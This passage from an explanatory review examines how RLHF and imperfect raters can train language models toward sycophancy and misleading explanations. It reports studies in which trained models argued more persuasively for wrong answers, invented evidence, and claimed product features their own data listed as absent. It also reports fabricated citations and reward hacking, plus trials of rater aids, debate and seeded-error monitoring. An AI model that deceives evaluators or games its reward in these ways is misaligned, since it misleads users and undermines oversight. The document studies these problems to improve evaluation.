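Light optimisation makes false explanations slightly rarer, but stronger optimisation favours the few false explanations that score highest. By β = 2, these make up almost all of the false ones. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen. A developer who checked only a lightly trained model would conclude that the feedback was working.

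The same problem arises if developers skip retraining and use the reward model to pick the highest-scoring of N answers, as Wu did. This method, called *best-of-N*, depends only on the order of the scores, not the size of the gaps. If every false explanation scores even slightly higher than every true one, and 30% of explanations are false, the user sees a true one only when all N are true. With four answers, the user sees a false explanation 76% of the time.

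The effect also depends on how many of the model's explanations were false before training. If the share was 1%, the gap of 0.5 would raise it to 2.7% at β = 2. The danger is greatest for questions on which the model is uncertain, which are probably often hard for raters too.

### How often reward models favour agreement

Whether these effects occur depends on how real reward models score true and false answers. To measure this, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them. Answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

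On most prompts, the reward models favoured the correction. This gives developers little reassurance, because the effect of training on each prompt depends on the reward gap for that prompt. When the researchers increased N in best-of-N selection, the model agreed with users' mistakes more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others.

That result is close to what the algebra guarantees, so the 30–40% figure is more informative. It comes from answers that a model was instructed to write, and the rewards might balance differently for answers a chatbot would give without those instructions. Every prompt also contained a user's mistake. Researchers could adapt the method to causal claims by comparing the scores of 64 true explanations of a fact with those of 64 explanations that reverse the reason.

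Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy, a penalty subtracted from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief. The penalty should be just large enough to stop agreement from increasing (0.5 in the first worked example). They cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy, but they haven't tested their own. The penalty requires an automatic way to detect the unwanted trait. A program can often detect agreement by comparing the answer with the user's message, but to detect a false explanation it would need the correct one. A developer who had such a program could use it instead of the raters.

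### A training run that made raters less accurate

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models with RLHF and had people judge outputs from before and after the training. In one task, the models answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for their choice. In the other, they wrote short programs.

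For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. They trained the *task-specific* one on people's verdicts about similar answers and arguments, and the *general* one on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. Raters in a pilot study had tested each program with an average of 2.4 simple inputs, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the benchmark's two easiest tests.

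The judges were 35 experienced readers (including teachers, writers and editors) and 10 students with programming experience. They didn't know which model had written an output. Readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, but passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), far too long to read closely in that time. Readers earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

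| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False-positive rate after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Wrong judgments before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Wrong judgments after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Change in share of outputs accepted | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |

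The models barely became more accurate. After they were trained with the task-specific reward, the readers were wrong more than half the time.

The table's figures suggest that the rise in false positives was more than a shift in response bias. If the models' accuracy stayed exactly the same, the changes in acceptance and in wrong judgments together imply the following for every 100 outputs:

| | Extra wrong outputs accepted | Extra right outputs accepted |
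|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 11 | −5 |
| Reading, general reward | 8 | 1 |
| Programming | 14 | 0 |

The judges' sensitivity therefore fell, though they don't seem to have become careless. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

### The faults that training removed

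The judges' written comments help explain the change. They noticed that before training, the model sometimes started by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, it argued for its wrong answers more consistently. It also invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics that weren't in the passage.

One question was how hybrid open-access journals differ from full ones. The right answer was that only some articles in hybrid journals are free to read. Both the untrained and the trained model chose the other option, that hybrid journals follow "green" practices and full ones "gold". The untrained model's explanation was that hybrid journals mix gold and green, and a judge pointed out that this didn't match its answer. The trained model's argument was that hybrid journals let authors pay to make an article free and are therefore green. A judge found the logic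 reasonable, but nothing in the argument connects paying with being green.

Wen and colleagues call this a subtle causal fallacy. Strictly, the "since" gives a reason for a label, not a cause, but the fault resembles the one readers missed in the spray-can texts, where they accepted a "because" without working out the rule behind it. The paper presents a few such cases but doesn't count how often they occur, so they can't show how much of the rise in false positives came from faulty logical links and how much from invented evidence.

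Programs changed in a similar way. In one case, a judge was certain that a trained model's program was correct because it passed all four of the judge's tests, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. Trained models also wrote fewer programs with the kinds of mistake that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In both tasks, training seems to have been better at removing faults that judges could see than faults they couldn't.

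Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based only on whether the output was correct. These models became more accurate, and false positives rose much less. People found the reading model's arguments fairly unconvincing and often answered that they weren't sure. The comparison suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the wrong outputs more persuasive.

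### An audit of the experiment

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on this work, but found problems in its code. They published an audit in 2026 in the blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, as ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

They noticed a problem when their trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. The code was cutting off the model's input after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so in most cases the model could only guess an answer and then argue for it.

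The reward models had even less information. They were given the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the passage, so they could not check an argument against its source and could reward only how good it sounded. The auditors consider both problems major bugs that any developer would try to avoid, and argue that both would inflate the effect the paper was meant to measure.

They fixed the setup for the reading task with the general reward and reran the training. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, which required switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%.

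The original researchers replied that they had left the passage out deliberately. They argued that people with little time can't check every answer against a long article, so a reward model without the article imitates realistic supervision, and that human judges in earlier studies hadn't seen the whole text either. They added that popular training software often truncates inputs and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They stand by their claim that the experiment shows unintended deception.

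The auditors answer that the judges in those earlier studies had other ways to check an argument, and that the paper never describes these features of its setup. They are right that it doesn't disclose the shortened passages. An appendix table does list what the task-specific reward model received, and the passage isn't on the list, but few readers would have realised what that meant. The paper presents its training as standard practice, but the audit is persuasive that it isn't, since a developer who wanted a model to answer questions about a text would let it read the text.

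### What the audit leaves open

The audit repeated only one of the three training setups. The auditors expect the task-specific reward to have the same flaw, since that reward model didn't see the passage either, but they didn't retrain with it. For the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They didn't test how much difference this made.

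Their repairs also changed several things at once. To separate the effects, they kept the new model and prompts but brought back the shortened passages and the reward model without access to the text. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so access to the passage explains most of the improvement. But *reward hacking*, which the auditors had defined as rising reward with falling accuracy, didn't return. This contradicts the audit's summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing text. The new model or the new prompts must have been enough to prevent it.

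The definition is also narrower than the effect Wen and colleagues measured. A model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance, rather than falling, may well be learning to argue more persuasively. Only people's judgments could show whether its wrong answers became more convincing, and ICLR Blogposts reports no human study. The repaired model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody knows whether people would have found those wrong answers easier or harder to reject than the earlier ones.

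The false-positive rates in the original paper are therefore still valid for the models its judges saw, but they are poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. The auditors don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they accept that this has happened in released products where developers trained on users' reactions, as OpenAI did before it withdrew its GPT-4o update.

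How realistic the original setup is for causal explanations depends on who is rating. A reward model without the passage is much like a rater who doesn't know how pressure changes with depth and doesn't look it up. But the model in the experiment had lost most of its passage, while a modern chatbot usually has the relevant information. Neither team tested a model that has the information but whose evaluator can't check what it writes.

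### Models that know and users who can't check

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) come closer to that situation in *Machine Bullshit*. They built a simulated marketplace in which a user asks an AI assistant for a product with a particular feature, such as a certain screen resolution. The assistant has a table of the products' features, but the user sees only the prices. The researchers varied whether the table listed the feature as present, listed it as absent or left it blank.

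They compared a small model, Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF that aimed to satisfy users. Another language model classified what the assistant claimed.

| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the feature was present, before RLHF | Claimed the feature was present, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the assistant usually claimed that a product had the feature even when its own table listed the feature as absent. If its claims are scored like a rater's verdicts, with "present" as the correct case and "absent" as the wrong one, d′ falls from about 2.3 before training to 1.5 after. The model still distinguished the two cases, but much less well, and its answers had shifted strongly toward claiming the feature.

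This is roughly what the reweighting formula predicts if the reward favours positive claims regardless of the facts. Such a reward would multiply the odds of a positive claim by the same factor in every row. The factors were about 6 when the feature was present, 21 when the table was blank and 16 when the feature was absent. Training therefore increased the odds of a positive claim at least as much when the claim was false as when it was true.

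Liang and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions to estimate which claims the model judged likely to be true. They conclude that its knowledge of the facts had not become much worse, but that it reported them less faithfully. If the same happens with explanations, a chatbot could keep its knowledge of gases and still tell users what they like to hear about bubbles.

Shopping may be an especially bad case, though. The user hopes that the cheapest product has the feature, so a positive claim always pleases them more. Someone who asks why bubbles grow has no preferred answer unless they have already suggested one. The training also aimed at immediate satisfaction, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with raters whose job is to assess accuracy.

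People may have trouble even with that task. Liang and colleagues had participants label misleading techniques in a broader set of conversations, such as vague qualifiers and true statements that leave out something important. The participants hardly agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.03 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For their main results, the researchers relied on a model grader, which they had compared with the participants' majority verdicts.

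### Fabricated citations and other causes

An increase in false content after training doesn't always come from raters' preferences. Naboulsi (2026) examined invented references in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*. Like a false explanation, an invented reference can make an answer look as well supported as a real one would, unless someone looks it up.

This preregistered study tested 12 openly available models on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The models came from three families, each represented at four stages of training: a *base* model trained only to predict text, a version then trained to imitate written examples, a version also trained on preference comparisons, and the final release. On questions about real but rarely cited works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for final releases.

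Most of that rise came before any preference training. Across all the questions, the odds of a fabricated citation were about 10 times the base model's after the imitation stage and about 17 times after preference training, and they stayed there in the final release. Learning to imitate answers that contain references seems to be enough to make a model produce references, whether or not it has learned any real ones. Base models rarely cited anything, so their low rate of fabrication doesn't show that they cited accurately.

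The prompt also made a large difference. When Naboulsi asked the trained models for at least two citations, the share of answers with a fabricated one rose from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised the share much less. The models may simply have been following an instruction they couldn't follow without making up citations.

Naboulsi then tested whether a careless evaluator would reward this behaviour. A simple scoring model, which used only surface features such as the number of citations and whether the author names looked plausible, rated the final release above the base model in 86% of pairs. This fell to 52% when both answers had the same number of citations, so the ratings depended mostly on that number. A reward based on the number of citations would favour models that invent references, but the study had no human raters, so it can't show whether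 people also favour answers with more citations.

Naboulsi concludes that fake citations are "possibly, but not proven" to be reward hacking. The same caution applies to false causal claims. A model that has learned from thousands of examples that a good answer contains a "because" may supply one when it doesn't know the reason, even if no rater ever preferred a false explanation. To find out how much raters' errors contribute, researchers need to compare training runs that differ only in the reward, as Wen and colleagues did when they replaced their imitation of human judgment with the correct answers.

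## Trials of aids, experts and model graders: what makes judgments more accurate

If raters' errors can reach the model through training, an obvious remedy is to make the judgments more accurate. Researchers have given raters search results, suggested answers, opposing arguments and information about what happened next. They have also replaced ordinary raters with experts or other models. A good remedy should raise sensitivity (d′), but some of these changes may improve accuracy only by making raters accept more often. Most trials report only accuracy, so d′ usually has to be calculated from their published percentages.

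### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of fact-checking trials at Google DeepMind. Raters from Prolific judged 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Each sentence had a trusted label of accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker judged the same sentences by searching the web, quoting passages and reasoning about each claim. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed.

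The AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the raters was right 71.3%. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy overall, better than either alone.

The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people with the hard sentences, even though it was wrong about two in five of them. They gave one group of raters no help and showed nine other groups different parts of the AI's output. Only the group that saw search results and quoted evidence, with no reasoning or verdict, did significantly better than the group without help (73.3% against 69.3%).

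This group's judgments were right 79.3% of the time when the AI's hidden verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the AI was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, which is too small a difference to be reliable. If agreeing with the AI's verdict counts as accepting it, these figures give a d′ of 1.18 with the evidence and 0.85 without it. (The split figures also imply an unaided average of about 67%, not 69.3%, so the benefit may be slightly larger than reported.)

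Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts as well as the evidence were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy did not reliably change. If accuracy was unchanged, their d′ would be between 0.8 and 0.9, about the same as with no help. The evidence seems to have helped people judge, while the reasoning and verdict seem to have made them more likely to agree with the AI. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

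These d′ values measure how well raters distinguished the AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones. They don't show whether the evidence also made raters more likely to call a sentence accurate regardless of whether it was, because the published results are split by whether the AI was correct, not by whether the sentence was accurate.

The benefit also disappeared with practice. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer made a reliable difference on the hard sentences, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence made people less accurate. Practice may also explain part of an earlier result, in which combining the AI with evidence-assisted raters gave 91.3% accuracy, two points more than combining it with unaided raters. Those unaided judgments came from the first round. With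 unaided judgments from the last round, the combined accuracy was 90.3%.

For the diver sentence, a quotation about pressure and depth would settle whether pressure increases towards the surface. It would help less with the claim that bubbles grow because the water gets brighter, since both parts of that claim are true and only the causal link is false.

### Suggested answers and divided tasks

A larger trial had less encouraging results. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether a model was being deceptive or whether a plan for an AI agent was safe. They compared unaided raters with raters who had one of two aids:

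- *Suggested answers*: Anthropic's Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason.
- *Divided tasks*: Gemini split the question into parts, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

The majority view of three raters was correct 62.5% of the time with no aid, 61.7% with suggested answers and 64.5% with divided tasks. These averages are similar, but there were large changes in which questions people got right. The table splits the results by whether the AI was right and adds the evidence trial for comparison. Some of the figures for Shi and colleagues are calculated from other percentages in their paper.

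| | Raters correct when the AI was right | Raters correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues: no aid | 71% | 62% |
| Jain and colleagues: search results and evidence | 79% | 64% |
| Shi and colleagues: no aid (compared with Sonnet) | 76% | 37% |
| Shi and colleagues: suggested answers | 84% | 21% |
| Shi and colleagues: no aid (compared with Gemini) | 78% | 36% |
| Shi and colleagues: divided tasks | 89% | 22% |

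With either aid, raters corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes, which is a serious drawback for a developer who employs raters to catch them.

Response bias is easier to see in the questions about plans for AI agents. Unaided raters accepted about 10% of the detailed unsafe plans as safe. This rose to 19% with suggested answers and 15% with divided tasks, and raters also accepted more of the safe plans. The aids therefore seem to have made raters more willing to approve plans, regardless of any effect on their ability to tell safe plans from unsafe ones.

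Offering alternatives did little to protect raters from a wrong answer. On the questions about deception, Sonnet's top answer was sometimes wrong while another on its list was right. In those cases, raters who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from a random choice among three. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet ranked first, so the wrong answer may have come with a more convincing reason. The problem with divided tasks was that the model left people little to do except review its work. On questions about culture, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts itself.

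Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, so the aids may not have caused all of the differences. The table also uses each AI's answers from a separate test, which could differ from what raters saw. For example, on one set of factual questions, the AI could search the web in that test but not when it was helping raters. Suggested answers lowered accuracy by 26 points on those questions, while both aids raised it by more than 30 points on a set about bias and fairness.

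Combining people's answers with the AI's worked less well than in the Google DeepMind trials. Unaided raters were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of questions, so always choosing the right source could have raised Sonnet's accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 setups for choosing between the two answers. Even with the best-performing rule for each setup, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than using the better source for every question. The method depends on a confidence score that identifies the AI's mistakes, which seems hard to obtain across many kinds of task.

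### Critiques and debate

Another way to help a rater is to have a model point out possible faults. McAleese and colleagues (2024) built CriticGPT to find bugs in code. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did not do better than CriticGPT alone. They also mention a trade-off between how thorough a critique is and how many faults it falsely reports. A rater who believes a false report will reject a correct output, so a trial of whether a critic improves sensitivity has to measure how often it leads people to reject good work, as well as how many bugs are found.

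In a *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that exposing a false argument is easier than defending one. Early results were mixed. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that single-turn debate did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions, while Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate between more persuasive LLMs led to more truthful answers. According to Jain and colleagues, debate has helped only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, for example because they have read a text the judge hasn't.

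Their own 2025 trials included a simple debate, in which one group of raters saw two complete fact-checks side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. The debaters could not reply to each other. These raters did about as well as unaided raters, both when the AI's usual verdict was right and when it was wrong. Overall, they did significantly worse than the group that saw only evidence. A single fact-check with a verdict had made people follow the AI too readily, and adding the opposing case removed both that effect and the benefit. Raters may have just ignored both arguments.

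The exam experiment's two-sided explanations, which are similar to debate, had somewhat more promising but statistically weak results. Debate might work better for a causal claim if it makes the models argue about a fact that the rater can check. Two models that disagreed about the diver's bubbles would have to disagree about whether pressure rises or falls towards the surface, which a rater could look up. Neither the fact-checking debate nor the exam experiment tested this on explanations whose only fault was the causal link.

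### Feedback after the consequences

Raters normally judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, but *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes waiting until afterwards. Someone who has just talked to a shopping chatbot can only guess whether the product will suit them, and the chatbot can influence that guess by exaggerating. Once they know whether the product has the feature they wanted, exaggerating no longer improves the chatbot's rating.

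Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so the researchers simulated them for training. The chatbots, based on small Llama models, could see product details hidden from the customer, as in the *Machine Bullshit* experiment. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, rather than a person, played the customer and gave all the training ratings. It chose a product, found out whether the product met the customer's requirement and then rated the chatbot. For comparison, the researchers trained other chatbots on ratings that the simulated customer gave before finding out.

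The simulation can remove the incentive to mislead even if it isn't perfectly accurate. Its predictions don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't improve its rating by making the customer too optimistic. An inaccurate simulation could still reward bad advice for other reasons.

Two hundred real people took part in a later test. In a mock shop, each received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asked a chatbot about three products. They rated the chatbot. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

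| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The score in the third row is 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if they bought a product without the required feature. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1.

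Before people knew the outcome, they rated the two chatbots almost the same. Afterwards, they rated the better one about 0.8 standard deviations higher. Knowing the outcome made the ratings more sensitive to the difference between the chatbots, but it didn't make people better at judging a chatbot's claims from the text. The purchases were pretend, and the test covered only ten scenarios.

Causal explanations are harder to check with feedback after the event, because a false explanation can predict the right outcome. Someone who believes that rising pressure makes bubbles grow, and that pressure increases towards the surface, will correctly expect a balloon to swell on the way up and shrink on the way down. They would discover the mistake only if they looked at a pressure gauge, or squeezed the balloon in a pressure chamber and watched it shrink, because in those tests the true and false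 explanations predict different results.

### Experts with the full materials

In *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave experts nearly everything they could need to check explanations from three systems. These systems use language models to fix faulty programs and describe what was wrong. Such a description is a causal claim that a particular mistake in the code makes the program fail.

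In one example, a function can fail because it returns a piece of text without first checking that the text exists. One system's explanation attributed the failure to returning the text at all. Its repair passed every available test but was still wrong. A rater who relied on the tests would probably have accepted both the repair and the explanation.

Each expert had three to five years' experience in programming and program repair. For each explanation, they saw the faulty program, the system's repair, a human developer's correct repair, the bug report and the tests that exposed the fault. Two experts judged each explanation independently, and a third, more experienced expert joined the discussion if they disagreed or either was unsure.

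They found that 1,217 of the 1,756 explanations (69.3%) were incorrect, though an appendix gives 1,219. The error rate ranged from 57.1% for the best system to 87.5% for the worst. The best system used GPT-4o and the others used CodeLlama, an older and smaller model, so the figures don't describe current systems.

The paper reports that labelling the whole set took 178 hours, at an average of 183 seconds per judgment. Those figures match only if each explanation counts twice, once for each of the two experts, so one expert alone would have needed about 89 hours. The total therefore seems to exclude time spent settling disagreements.

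The experts' verdicts had a published Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If each expert called about 69% of the explanations incorrect, and we ignore the "unsure" verdicts, this implies that they disagreed on about 9%, or roughly 165 explanations. If their mistakes were also independent and equally common, each expert would have been right about 95% of the time. This corresponds to a d′ of about 3.3, far higher than in any of the trials with ordinary raters.

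This estimate could be too generous, because two experts who saw the same developer's repair could make the same mistake. The study also had no experts who worked without these materials, so we can't tell how much of their success came from expertise and how much from having the answer in front of them. The neuroscientists who took the BrainBench test had expertise but no sources, and were right 63% of the time. The tasks were very different, but the contrast suggests that materials matter a great deal, and that three minutes per explanation can be enough when someone else has already gathered the evidence.

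### Model graders on causal links

Few developers could have experts spend 178 hours on every 1,756 explanations, which is one reason to use model graders. Nguyen Tung and colleagues developed an automatic detector that rewrites a faulty program into several versions, some with the same fault and some with a different one. The system being tested must explain how to repair each version and say whether each new explanation also applies to the original program. Contradictory answers count against its original explanation.

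The detector's d′ against the experts' verdicts was between 1.1 and 1.3 for the three systems. For the best system, the detector accepted 91% of the correct explanations but also half of the incorrect ones. Using a stronger outside model, Claude Opus 4.5, to look for the contradictions lowered d′ to between 0.8 and 1.1. When the detector missed an incorrect explanation, it was usually because the system kept defending that same explanation, which a consistency test can't detect.

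*CLEAR-3K* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2025) tests the causal link more directly, using 3,008 school exam questions that each pair an assertion with a reason. In 1,895 pairs both statements are true, but the reason explains the assertion in only 1,177 of them. One question pairs the cerebellum's role in coordinating movement with the medulla's role in controlling coughing and sneezing. Both facts are about the brain, but neither explains the other. Similarly, in "The bubbles grow because the water gets brighter towards the surface", both parts are true, but the brightness doesn't explain the growth.

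The researchers asked 21 open models whether each reason explained its assertion. The table shows results for some of these models on the pairs where both statements are true.

| Model | Accepted real explanations | Accepted non-explanations | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 12% | 13% | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 70% | 32% | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 85% | 36% | 1.39 |
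| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 93% | 64% | 1.12 |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion | 80% | 24% | 1.55 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 85% | 31% | 1.53 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models accept reasons too readily without getting better at recognising real ones, but the table only partly supports this. The largest Llama model accepts reasons more readily than the smallest, but its sensitivity (d′) is also much higher. The conclusion fits the two Qwen models better, since the larger one accepts more reasons, real or not, and has almost the same d′ as the smaller one.

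The paper also reports that models accepted non-explanations more often when the two statements were similar in meaning. Readers show the same weakness when they miss that the question about the ark names Moses instead of Noah. The differences in similarity were fairly small, so the models can't have relied on similarity alone.

Most of the models detected false facts more easily than missing causal links. Qwen 3 with 14 billion parameters rejected 94% of the pairs in which one statement was false, compared with 76% of the pairs in which both were true but not causally related. It would therefore probably judge the chatbot's reversed claim about pressure more accurately than the claim about brightness.

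### Altered scientific answers

In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025) tested models on longer texts. They altered 1,001 answers from a strictly moderated science forum on Reddit, reversing a statement or replacing a term in each, such as "DNA" with "RNA". The changes cover scientific facts of all kinds, not only causal ones.

GPT-4o was right 67% of the time when it judged one answer at a time and 60% when it had to choose between the original and the altered version. Guessing would score 50% on either task. The drop is surprising because a grader comparing two answers can see exactly where they differ. If GPT-4o had no bias on single answers, its sensitivity (d′) was about 0.9, and signal detection theory predicts about 73% accuracy on the comparisons. Accuracy was lower on comparisons than on single answers for six of the nine models tested and higher for the other three, by six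 points in one case.

Graders also sometimes reached a correct verdict without finding the error. When asked to locate a replaced term, GPT-4o succeeded 47% of the time. In most of their failures, the models marked words unrelated to the error. A developer who checks only the accuracy of a grader's verdicts could therefore trust a grader whose stated reasons are wrong.

The answer key is somewhat uncertain too. On a sample of 100 altered answers, pairs of human annotators agreed 73% of the time on whether an answer met the requirements for inclusion. An answer had to be false and coherent, with its error correctly marked, so not all the disagreements were about the science.

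Most of the models tested are now well behind the leading systems, so these scores are a poor guide to how a current model would grade. The tests are still useful, because a developer can run a new grader on questions like those in CLEAR-3K and calculate its d′ before relying on it. This won't reveal every weakness, since some graders also fail to detect when someone misreports the grader's earlier choice.

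### A rating form for the diver sentence

The trials suggest that raters need evidence more than another opinion, and that they should judge whether a stated fact is true separately from whether it causes the outcome. The form below separates these two judgments for two false explanations of why a diver's bubbles grow as they rise. The first is that pressure increases towards the surface, and the second is that the water gets brighter.

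| Question | "Pressure increases" | "Water gets brighter" | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the effect real? | Yes | Yes | Evidence helped raters check factual sentences; inferred for causal claims |
| 2. Is the stated cause real? | No, pressure falls | Yes | As for question 1 |
| 3. Would the cause produce the effect? Write the rule. | No, higher pressure shrinks a gas | No, light doesn't expand a bubble | Tested on readers; inferred for raters |
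| 4. Does anything earlier in the text contradict it? | Only if the text has given the correct pressures | Only if the text has given another sole cause | Tested on readers, who still missed many contradictions |
| 5. What evidence did you consult? | A diving manual, for example | A physics textbook, for example | Inferred |

Question 3 asks for a written rule because the spray-can readers seemed to work one out only when their task required it. A rater who knows nothing about gases could still believe a false rule, so the form also asks for evidence.

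The answer to question 5 should include a source and the passage the judgment is based on. This would let a second person check the judgment quickly, much as the developer's repair helped the programming experts. It would also make it harder for raters to base their other answers on a first impression, as Hosking and colleagues suspected their raters did.

The evidence trial suggests that an AI system helping with the form should supply quotations and hide its verdict. Shi and colleagues also propose collecting the rater's judgment before showing any advice, but they did not test this. None of the trials described here tested the whole form. Completing it would take longer than giving a single score, and practised raters might gain little from it, as they gained little from the evidence.

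### Seeded errors

A developer can find out whether the form works by mixing in explanations already verified as true or false, without telling raters which ones they are. These *seeded* items let the developer measure each rater's hit rate and false-positive rate during ordinary work. The suggestion to monitor paid raters of AI explanations this way is inferred from the reading experiments, which also relied on planted errors.

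In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning papers, each contradicted by something elsewhere in the same paper. Two language models that reviewed the papers detected 12.1% of the errors with ordinary instructions and 22.2% when told to cross-check the paper's claims. With ordinary instructions, neither model caught any of the reversed trends, such as "accuracy improves with depth" changed to "accuracy degrades with depth". Detection rates alone can't show whether the extra instruction raised sensitivity.

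Including true items solves this problem. Suppose a developer gives a rater 40 true and 40 false explanations under three conditions. All the figures here are invented.

| | True ones accepted | False ones accepted | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score only | 34 of 40 (85%) | 14 of 40 (35%) | 75% | 1.42 |
| Overall score, with a warning about errors | 30 of 40 (75%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 77.5% | 1.52 |
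| Five questions | 34 of 40 (85%) | 6 of 40 (15%) | 85% | 2.07 |

The warning nearly halves the number of false explanations the rater accepts, but mostly by making the rater stricter. With the five questions, the rater accepts even fewer false explanations and no fewer true ones, so sensitivity improves.

Forty items of each kind are too few to measure one rater precisely. The measured false-positive rate of 35% is consistent with a true rate from 22% to 50%, and the difference in d′ between the first and last rows has a standard error of about 0.47. Pooling ten such raters would reduce that standard error to about 0.15, enough to detect a difference of 0.65.

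The two rates also help to interpret the rater's other work. Suppose that the rater in the first row accepts 72% of the ordinary, unverified explanations. If s is the share that are actually true, then

0.72 = 0.85s + 0.35(1 − s)

which gives s = 0.74. About 13% of the explanations this rater accepts would then be false. A developer could send a sample of them to experts, or give the rater's approvals less weight in training.

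This calculation works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the natural ones. A developer should plant several kinds, including reversed reasons and true facts that don't cause the effect, and measure each kind separately. People also have to check the planted items. When Wang and colleagues used a language model to alter scientific answers, only 57% to 58% of the results in their final batch passed human review. Some of the rest might have been obviously wrong. Others might still have been true, so a rater who correctly accepted them would have been marked wrong.

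The proportion of errors also matters, and may have affected Frick and Schüler's readers, who rarely saw a contradiction. If half of a rater's items are false, the rater may become much more suspicious than usual, and the measured false-positive rate will then be lower than it would be in ordinary work. Planting fewer errors avoids this, but collecting enough of them to measure a rater's sensitivity then takes longer.
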